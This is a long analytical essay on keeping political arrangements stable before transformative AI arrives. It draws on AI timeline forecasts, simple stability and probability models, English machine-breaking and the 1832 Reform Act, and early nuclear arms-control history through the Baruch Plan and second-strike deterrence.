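# Political stability in the years before transformative AI

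## What it means for a stage on the way to transformative AI to be stable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The interim period is the time between now and its arrival. Plans for getting through this period safely usually describe the intended outcome, such as a treaty in force or AI systems whose goals match human interests, in more detail than the political arrangements on the way. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* counts this transition as part of the field's subject. It includes the length of the interim period among its "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which policies are workable.

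As of December 2026, informed guesses about when transformative AI will arrive range from about one year to several decades away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are at the short end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They moved their dates after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported similar dates for superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) in Defense One, a military news site. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's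 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the long end. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

These groups forecast different things, which accounts for part of the gap. The panel also estimated AI's social impact by 2040, giving a 70% chance that it at least matches that of electricity and a 35% chance that it at least matches that of agriculture. If the industrial revolution ranks somewhere between the two, the panel's odds of transformative AI by 2040 lie between those figures. Some evidence favors earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters,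 people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that current methods could equally hit their limits by the end of the decade. They add that the change may come as a series of upheavals with no single arrival date. If the short forecasts are right, the political arrangement that has to hold is whichever one exists in early 2027, but if 2050 is right, an arrangement made now has to last through six American presidential elections.

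### Stages and the pressures on them

A plan for the interim period is a sequence of stages. Each stage is an intermediate political arrangement with an authority that decides who may build what, a rule that the authority applies, and an exit condition that ends the stage. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes a stage in which the authority is a consortium led by the United States and China. The rule stops progress in AI software just short of an intelligence explosion (very fast progress caused by AI systems doing AI research), while the stock of computing hardware keeps growing. The stage ends when researchers have solved the main safety problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the parties can keep extending the arrangement if the problems remain unsolved.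 Nobody therefore knows in advance how many years the stage has to last.

Three kinds of pressure can end a stage early.

Backlash is organised public opposition strong enough to change policy, elections or public order. It can strain even an arrangement that restricts AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, predicts American political pressure for a cap on robots before 2031 and weaker pressure in China. This difference would make a joint deal harder to negotiate.

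An arms race is a competition in which each side speeds up or cuts back on safety because it fears the other will get ahead. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the example of a government that suspects a rival of secretly starting an intelligence explosion. That government has a motive to start one first, even if it would have preferred that nobody did.

An institutional shock is a sudden event that tests the authorities, such as an accident, a court ruling, a coup or a change of government. For example, Kokotajlo worries that one president could agree to a complete halt to AI development and the next could do something completely different.

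The pressures feed each other. Backlash can produce the election that brings in the new president, and the new president can restart the race.

### Four questions

Stability is the tendency of a stage to last, or to recover after a disturbance, until its purpose is served. A judgement about a particular stage breaks down into four questions:

1. Can the stage be reached from where the world is now?
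2. Does it last long enough to meet its exit condition?
3. Is it self-enforcing, or does it need continued political will?
4. If it fails, does it fail safely?

How hard an arrangement is to reach and how long it lasts are separate questions. A treaty might be nearly impossible to sign but very durable once signed, while an informal understanding between companies might take a week to reach and collapse within a month. How long an arrangement needs to last also depends on what has to be done in that time. Three years of restraint is plenty for installing monitoring equipment, but far too short for a research problem that takes thirty.

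An arrangement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer. Suppose a state gains 10 units by cheating undetected and loses 30 if the others catch and punish it. It then expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If the gain rises to 90 because a cheat could build more powerful AI, that threshold rises to 75%. The same treaty with the same inspectors can therefore be self-enforcing in one year and not in another. This is one cause of the commitment problem, in which a side that will later be strong enough to break a bargain cannot credibly promise to keep it.

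The other side must also be willing to impose the penalty. If everyone expects the injured party to back down, the expected penalty falls from 30 toward zero, and the stage's stability depends on political will. Better monitoring improves only the chance of detection. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can establish that a state broke a rule, but inspection gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change.

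A stage fails safely if its collapse leaves the world no worse placed than before the stage began. Forethought argues that the hardware-building pause in *Plan A by AI 2040* could fail unsafely, a risk that is easy to overlook because delay looks like a gain however it ends. By 2033 the world's stock of AI computing power would have grown about a hundredfold, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause broke down in 2033, the explosion that followed would therefore be some 25 times faster than the one it had postponed. *Plan A* has the fair reply that researchers would also have spent those years learning how to control AI, which would lower the risk. Whether the pause fails safely depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

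### Why a stable stage need not be popular or good

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of public trust in AI that governments use for decisions such as allocating welfare. The paper defines stability as eventual recovery from a disturbance. In the model, stability is separate from public trust, so trust is not a gauge of stability.

The model tracks trust and controversy. Each simulated person's trust in the next period is a blend of the trust of the people around them and their own initial trust, minus a deduction for current controversy. Controversy is the sum of a baseline rate and a memory of past controversy. A fraction γ of that memory carries over from one period to the next, current controversy adds a fraction β of itself, and trust adds a small amount, on the assumption that people pay more attention to the failures of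 a system they rely on. The coefficients that link one period to the next form a single matrix. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows in each period, so the system recovers if the spectral radius is below one.

With the basic settings that Lai and colleagues chose, this factor is very nearly β + γ. If β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.9, and about 35% of a disturbance remains after ten periods. If β rises to 0.55, so that controversies lead to more controversy, the factor becomes about 1.05, and the same disturbance grows to more than two and a half times its original size after twenty periods.

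The matrix does not include initial trust, which affects the level at which the system settles but not whether it returns to that level after a disturbance. A sceptical public can therefore have little trust but recover quickly from each scandal, while a trusting public can be close to instability and recover slowly. For example, if 99% of a disturbance remains after each period, it takes about 69 periods to halve.

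That is enough to show that a system people trust is not necessarily stable, but it is not evidence about any actual country. Lai and colleagues have not fitted the coefficients to data, and their simulations have five or ten people in them. The equations are linear, which rules out tipping points, and contain no random events. In the model, a scandal disturbs trust and controversy but cannot alter the coefficients, so it can never make a stable system unstable. An institutional shock, such as a coup or a ruling that strips a regulator of its powers, changes the structure itself. The model is therefore a better guide to backlash than to the other two pressures, and it applies to treaties between rival states only by analogy.

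A stable stage is not necessarily a good one. Calm can return because officials fixed the problem or because the people harmed gave up, and the equations are the same in both cases. The extreme case is a stable, global authoritarian regime, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among the catastrophes to avoid. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

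### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a plan has four stages, each with an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones held. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the plan is more likely than not to fail at some stage. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance of holding, each stage would need a chance of nearly 95%.

The 41% chance that all four stages hold changes if shared causes link them. Suppose the coming years are equally likely to be calm or turbulent, and each stage has a 95% chance of holding in calm years and a 65% chance in turbulent ones. At the start, each stage still has an 80% chance of holding, but the chance that all four hold is now the average of 0.95⁴ and 0.65⁴, or about 50%. If the first three stages hold, the years are probably calm, and the fourth has an 88% chance of holding. If a single shock decided the outcome of every stage, all four would hold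 or fail together, and the chance that they all hold would be 80%.

Correlation of this sort raises the chance that every stage in a chain survives, but lowers the chance that at least one of several backups does. If two independent arrangements each have an 80% chance of surviving, there is a 96% chance that at least one survives. If the same election or war would end both, the second adds nothing and the chance falls back to 80%.

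Success at one stage can also make the next harder. For example, hardware could accumulate during a long pause and be available to whoever broke the pause. If the chances of success at four successive stages are 80%, 75%, 70% and 65%, a plan has only about a 27% chance of completing all four.

Risk per year is often more useful than risk per stage. The AI Futures Project's own analysis, as Friedman reports it, gives the US-China agreement in *Plan A* roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the yearly risk r is constant, then (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.52, and r is about 6.3%. At that rate, an agreement has an 82% chance of lasting three years intact and a 21% chance of lasting the 24 years to 2050. The constant rate is a simplification, since real risk is probably concentrated around elections and leadership changes and may rise as the gains from cheating grow. The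 48% is itself a judgement, with no track record of similar treaties behind it. Still, the conversion shows how much depends on the exit condition, because at the same yearly risk, a stage that can finish its work in three years is much more likely to last long enough than one that needs a generation.

### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher classify the arrangements that might fill the interim period into four scenarios. For each, they ask what preconditions would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, how a transition to another strategy might reduce them, and what a successful end would look like. They then list about 400 research questions. The ratings in the table are theirs.

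| Scenario | Who builds advanced AI | What stability depends on | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Nobody, until it is safe to resume | Monitoring, enforcement and lasting political will | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | A project led by the US government | A lead over rivals, kept without war or abuse of power | High | Low | High | High |
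| Light touch | Private companies | Governments staying out as AI gains military value | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states, slowly | Each side's ability to watch and disable the other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt gets the best ratings, which is unsurprising because Barnett and Scher favour one, regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and derived the ratings mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. A reader who thinks AI will be easier to control would lower two of the "High" entries in the loss-of-control column and find the national project less alarming, though its war and lock-in ratings would stand. The halt is weak on the first of the four questions. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a halt, so they proposed building the legal and technical "off switch"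 in advance.

Their least contentious judgement is that they had seen no credible account of how light touch, the scenario closest to the world in which they were writing, stays stable in the long run, because they expected governments to step in once AI mattered enough to armies and economies. They also drew a tree of the routes from one scenario to another. It omits failures because, as a note beneath it explains, they made the simplifying assumption that the world avoids catastrophe at every step.

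## Machine-breaking and reform in England, 1811 to 1834

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution, so the politics of that revolution are a natural first test of what a political order can survive. In Britain, average real wages stagnated between 1770 and 1840, and fell for the lowest paid, while output per worker grew by 46% and industrialists' rate of profit doubled. *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (Frey, 2019) uses these figures to argue that the workers who smashed machines were right to fight back, since they were not going to benefit. Between 1811 and 1834, England went through two waves of machine-breaking, a crisis over who could vote and a harsh reform of poor relief. There was no revolution, although the people who lost most from mechanisation got almost nothing in return.

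### The Luddites

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, began breaking the frames of employers who cut their pay or sold shoddy goods. The attacks spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers wrecked shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where workers attacked power looms. The men claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Prices were rising while their wages fell. They had very little welfare to fall back on (essay in Project Syndicate, 2014).

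The losers were mostly skilled craftsmen. Power belonged to a Parliament of landowners, businessmen, lawyers and soldiers, and at most 3% of the English population could vote for it. In 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which made wrecking a textile machine a capital offence. Lord Byron had opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government sent thousands of troops to the Midlands and the North, and the Luddite movement died out soon after a run of trials in 1813, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*. Project Syndicate reports that more than a hundred Luddites were hanged or transported to Australia.

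Order held because the Luddites could damage property but not threaten the state. They worked in separate trades and districts, and nobody in Parliament needed their support.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers were the next group to break machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one let a worker do the work of ten. Labourers in Kent began to riot in August 1830, and by 1832 there had been about 3,000 incidents across the country, making this by far the largest case of popular unrest in England since 1700. The rioters broke machines, burned farmhouses and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". They also drove out overseers of the poor, the parish officials who handed out relief, according to a policy brief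 quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

Machines were only one of the labourers' grievances. The weather and the harvest were poor, and enclosure had taken away the common land where many had kept a cow or some sheep. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to separate the effect of the machines from that of other causes. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in official surveys of agriculture, and matched both to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

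That comparison could mislead. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some unrecorded feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their politics. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine led to about 6.4 more riots (0.218/0.034). The assumption is reasonable because the share of heavy soil had no relation to poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830.

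The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Recorded machines averaged 0.062 per parish, so at 6.4 riots each they would account for 0.39 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. At the low end of the margin of error, about 3.2 riots per machine, they would account for roughly two-thirds of the riots. A plain regression that ignores the soil gives less than 0.4 riots per machine, or under a tenth of the riots. This estimate is probably too low, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement mentioning one.

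The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre as in the other half, presumably because labourers near a centre could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

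Army units put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the Crown commuted. The labourers may still have succeeded in slowing mechanisation. In the 2017 working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. They left this result out of the 2020 article, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

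### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. The Whigs, led by Earl Grey, wanted to give votes to more property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities. The Tories opposed these changes. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, too narrow a margin to get it through the House of Lords. Grey therefore asked the King for an election and won a solid majority.

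In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether the riots had helped the Whigs. They counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies, which rose overall from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. After allowing for earlier election results, patronage, voting rules and the local economy, they found that each additional nearby riot was associated with a gain of 0.47 percentage points in that share. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before almost all of them, so it is less likely that they broke out in places that already leaned towards the Whigs.

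Two other methods gave larger estimates. When Aidt and Franck matched constituencies that had seen more than one riot with similar ones that had not, the riots appeared to have raised the average Whig share by about 11 points. They also used walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent to predict how many riots a place had, because the riots spread along the roads from there and walking time should not otherwise affect the vote. This gave an estimate of 2.5 points per riot, or 24 points at the average of 9.5 nearby riots, which is far more than the whole swing.

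Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots, but this depends on the method used to estimate the riots' effect. In their plain regression, the riots added only about 5.2 points. They describe this as about half of the Whigs' gain, but it is nearer 38%. Subtracting 5.2 points leaves the Whigs with 51.4% of English seats, still a majority. Subtracting the 11 points estimated by the matching method leaves them with 45.6%. There is good evidence that the riots moved votes, but it is less clear that they decided the election.

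The rural riots may also have frightened voters more than politicians. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that violent unrest in towns influenced how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, but unrest in the countryside did not. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were also important, and some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

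The bill nearly failed twice more. The Lords rejected it later in 1831, and in May 1832 Grey offered to resign, which set off unrest in the industrial towns. King William IV then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way rather than lose their majority. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still had no vote.

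The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites share power to solve a commitment problem. Rulers who face a revolt can promise higher wages or better relief, but everyone expects them to break the promise once the revolt is over. The right to vote is much harder to take back. Aidt and Franck argue that voters in 1831 hoped a limited extension of the franchise would satisfy middle-class dissidents who might otherwise have used the labourers' riots to start a revolution. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats of revolution also prompted pre-emptive reforms elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe.

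### The New Poor Law of 1834

The labourers had received no such commitment, and two years later their position got worse. A royal commission on poor relief had asked what caused the unrest of 1830. Aidt and Franck note that it blamed low pay and lack of work for 300 of the 410 cases it examined, and agitators or beer shops for the rest. Parliament nevertheless made relief harder to get. The New Poor Law of 1834 grouped parishes into unions under a central authority and aimed to help able-bodied people only inside workhouses, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer.

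Whigs and Tories had agreed that the old system needed reform, and the property owners who paid for it expected to save money. The commitment theory predicts that an elite will treat people without votes this way once the danger has passed. The law met local resistance and added to the grievances behind Chartism, the mass campaign for male suffrage that began in 1838, but no later rural uprising matched the scale of 1830.

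### Explaining why the order held

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey argues that mechanisation went ahead in Britain because the government sided with those who gained from it. Rulers had often blocked machines that might put people out of work, because they feared unrest. As late as the start of the nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. FEPS's *Automation*, a review of the book, gives two reasons why Britain was different. A new commercial class profited from the machines and had influence in Parliament, and rivalry with foreign powers persuaded the rest of the elite that holding technology back would weaken the country. This rivalry was an early form of arms-race pressure, and in Britain it outweighed the fear of unrest.

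The Luddite years fit this argument closely, but the Swing riots fit it less well. The government again sided with the machine owners and won, yet if the 2017 working paper is right, farmers in the riot areas were slow to buy new machines for decades afterwards. An army could end a riot, but it could not ensure that nobody would burn a farmer's barn the following winter. Government support better explains why machines spread nationally than how fast they spread in a particular district.

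The American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a more general theory in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Economic change brings new groups into politics. Order holds if parties, legislatures and courts can absorb their demands, but if the groups mobilise faster than these institutions can respond, the result is riots, coups or revolution. The reform crisis looks like a good example. Of the large industrial cities outside London, only Liverpool had its own members of Parliament, while organisations such as the Birmingham Political Union were mobilising people who had none. The Reform Act gave the unrepresented cities seats. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that petitioning then increased in the newly represented areas, so people became more politically active after 1832, but through a channel that Parliament could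 handle.

The labourers are harder to fit into Huntington's theory. Parliament never met their demands, but order held because the army was reliable and the labourers had no union or party. A defender of Huntington could reply that people so badly organised did not count as mobilised. But unless someone measures mobilisation and institutional strength before the outcome is known, the theory can be made to fit almost any result. Frey's argument fits the events of 1812 better than Huntington's does, though Huntington's is the better fit for 1832.

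### When the losers can vote

Frey thinks the main difference between then and now is that the Luddites had no political rights, while people who lose out today can vote. Research on industrial robots gives some idea of how they vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because automation affects which jobs people end up in, they estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. In a 2019 working paper, Anelli and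 his co-authors also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

American results are similar. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local labour markets with more robots. It estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election. She would then have won the electoral college by 278 votes to 260, according to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect could have changed the result, as could many other things.

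Pressure from automation does not always push voters to the right. In West Germany, regions with more technological innovation moved on average towards socially progressive parties, and total employment there did not fall. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that the decline of trade unions partly explains why the reaction elsewhere was right-wing. If so, the political direction of a backlash depends partly on which organisations take it up.

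Some of what happened in England should carry over to AI. Machines caused the most unrest where people had no other work, and the gains from the machines could have paid for compensation. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms which adopt robots tend to be successful and so produce resources for redistribution. England had such resources in 1834, but the people who controlled them had little reason to share them once the riots were over.

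Governments may have much less time to respond to transformative AI than they had with the threshing machine. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, farmers began buying it in large numbers after 1810, and the labourers rose in 1830, 44 years after the invention. On the shorter forecasts for AI, governments would have a few years at most. Moving to other work would also help less if AI affected most occupations at once, because there would be no equivalent of the nearby manufacturing town where farm labourers could find work.

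Democracies cannot rely on repression either, or not for long. A Parliament chosen by 3% of the population could send troops against the other 97% without risking defeat at the next election, so the government of 1812 could protect the machines for as long as the army obeyed it. Opposition to AI in the United States today comes largely from people who can vote, so it is less likely to lead to the destruction of property but can change policy much faster. An elected government that wants to keep an AI policy in place has to persuade enough of the losers to support it at each election.

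## Nuclear weapons from the American monopoly to the end of New START, 1945 to 2026

After 1945 the United States had a weapon that other states could learn to build. Unlike Parliament's decisions about England's machines, which needed no other country's agreement, any arrangement the United States chose had to survive a rival's reaction. The American monopoly lasted until 1949. For roughly the next decade, the United States and the Soviet Union could each hope to disarm the other by striking first. Mutual deterrence followed in the 1960s, and the two governments later negotiated limits on their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

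### The monopoly

The American monopoly held because the Soviet Union had not yet built the plants to make a bomb, and it did not depend on any other country's consent. It ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Later planners were more confident, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace this confidence to a belief that the Soviet Union lacked precision industry and high-grade uranium. Many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

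Since the monopoly was bound to end, American officials discussed both offering to share control of the technology before it did and attacking while the United States was still ahead.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading technical expert. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their proposal.

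The consultants did not think inspectors could enforce a ban if each country kept its own nuclear industry. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still do research and run power plants on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was useless for bombs. Violations would be easy to recognise, because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. Once the system was complete, if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

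Two of its technical assumptions were wrong. Denaturing does not work, and uranium is much more common than people thought in 1946. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that the abundance of uranium had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. Even if every country had signed in 1946, the system would have lost its main point of control within about a decade.

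The consultants gave less attention to how the world would get from the monopoly to the finished system. Control of raw materials had to come first, but they left the order of most other steps to negotiation. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, with bomb design last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year programme. The United States could keep making bombs after the Authority opened, until a date Washington would choose later. If the plan broke down during the transition, Barnard and colleagues wrote, the United States would be "in a favorable position", because it would still have nuclear plants on its territory. The consultants thought the order of the steps might determine whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

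### The Baruch Plan and the quarrel over sequence

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to block it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control and punishment was working. The plan also called for an early survey of uranium supplies, including those in the Soviet Union.

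Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and a committee under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would oversee compliance.

Neither order suited both sides, because each government had proposed a first step that was safe for itself but would endanger the other if the deal then collapsed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would by then have revealed its uranium deposits and perhaps its nuclear sites, which American bombers could attack, while the United States would still have all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could collect the information and then walk away. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed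 the weapon it was counting on to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe, and would have had no reliable way to tell whether Soviet scientists were still working on a bomb.

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared Baruch's plan to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

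The two countries might have traded many small concessions instead. The State Department had moved in that direction in December 1945, with a draft that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. But it was hard to find concessions of equal value. A country that kept its plants and expertise could rebuild the bombs it gave up, but it could not take back the location of a mine once a rival knew it. Monitoring was also a problem that no sequence of concessions could solve. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told Washington enough without seeming to Moscow like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state.

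The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Baruch had already told a New York audience that the United States would not sign any agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, which they could do under any voting rules. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

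A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The dispute over sequence could have defeated the plan even if both governments had been sincere, but it is doubtful that either was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related lesson for AI from Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

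### The debate on preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended by waging a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Preventive war never became official policy, but *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that senior people took it seriously. In 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the passage for Truman's attention.

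Public talk of preventive war grew after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him as head of its Air War College. Time's *Background For War* set out the reasoning that year: the American advantage would never be greater, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would soon be enough to destroy American industry, however many bombs the United States had.

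The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, is the best-known supposed advocate of attacking the Soviet Union. In 1957, shortly after his death, *Life* magazine attributed a remark to him: if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. Later writers date the remark to 1950, when the American monopoly was already over. His wife and daughter also thought he favoured an attack. These accounts are fairly good evidence of his private opinion, but they do not show that he advised the government to attack or that he based his view on game theory.

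One list of supporters of preventive war that includes von Neumann also names the physicist Leo Szilard, but Gene Dannen flatly rejects the claim that Szilard supported it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a more complicated case. *Russell and Preventive War* argues that critics overlook the condition in his policy, which was to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to give in. Russell admitted in 1959 that he had been prepared to carry out the threat, and someone who heard one of his speeches remembered him calling outright for an attack.

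Historians give several reasons why the United States did not attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it did not know where many of its targets were. The Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Europe. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. Americans were also tired of war, and many disliked the idea of striking first. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, but Gentile warns that the memoirs project later ideas about deterrence onto years when planners were preparing to win a war. Historians still disagree about how strong the temptation to strike first was. Two reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable thought Marc Trachtenberg had exaggerated it.

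Another explanation is that many officials saw no urgency because they overestimated the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that accurate intelligence about the Soviet programme might have prompted a war. If so, American ignorance helped to keep the peace, and Stalin had good reason to fear that inspections would lead to an attack.

The question of preventive war came up again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954. According to *A New Look at the New Look* in the Claremont Review of Books, Eisenhower generally believed that a country that resorts to force cannot know where it will end up.

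### Why a secure second strike steadied the balance

Through the 1950s both countries relied mainly on bombers at a limited number of airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy most of them. This gave each country a motive to launch a pre-emptive strike if the other seemed about to attack.

The motive to strike first depends on how much of the enemy's force would survive. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack, which would cause damage D. If the leader strikes first, a fraction s of the enemy's force survives and retaliates, causing damage of about sD. The expected damage from waiting is pD, so striking first looks better whenever p is greater than s. If only 10% of the enemy's bombers would survive, a leader who cares only about damage at home should attack once the risk of being attacked passes 10%. The enemy can do the same calculation,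 so each side has reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If 90% would survive, the threshold is 90%, and a false alarm or a tense week is much less likely to start a war.

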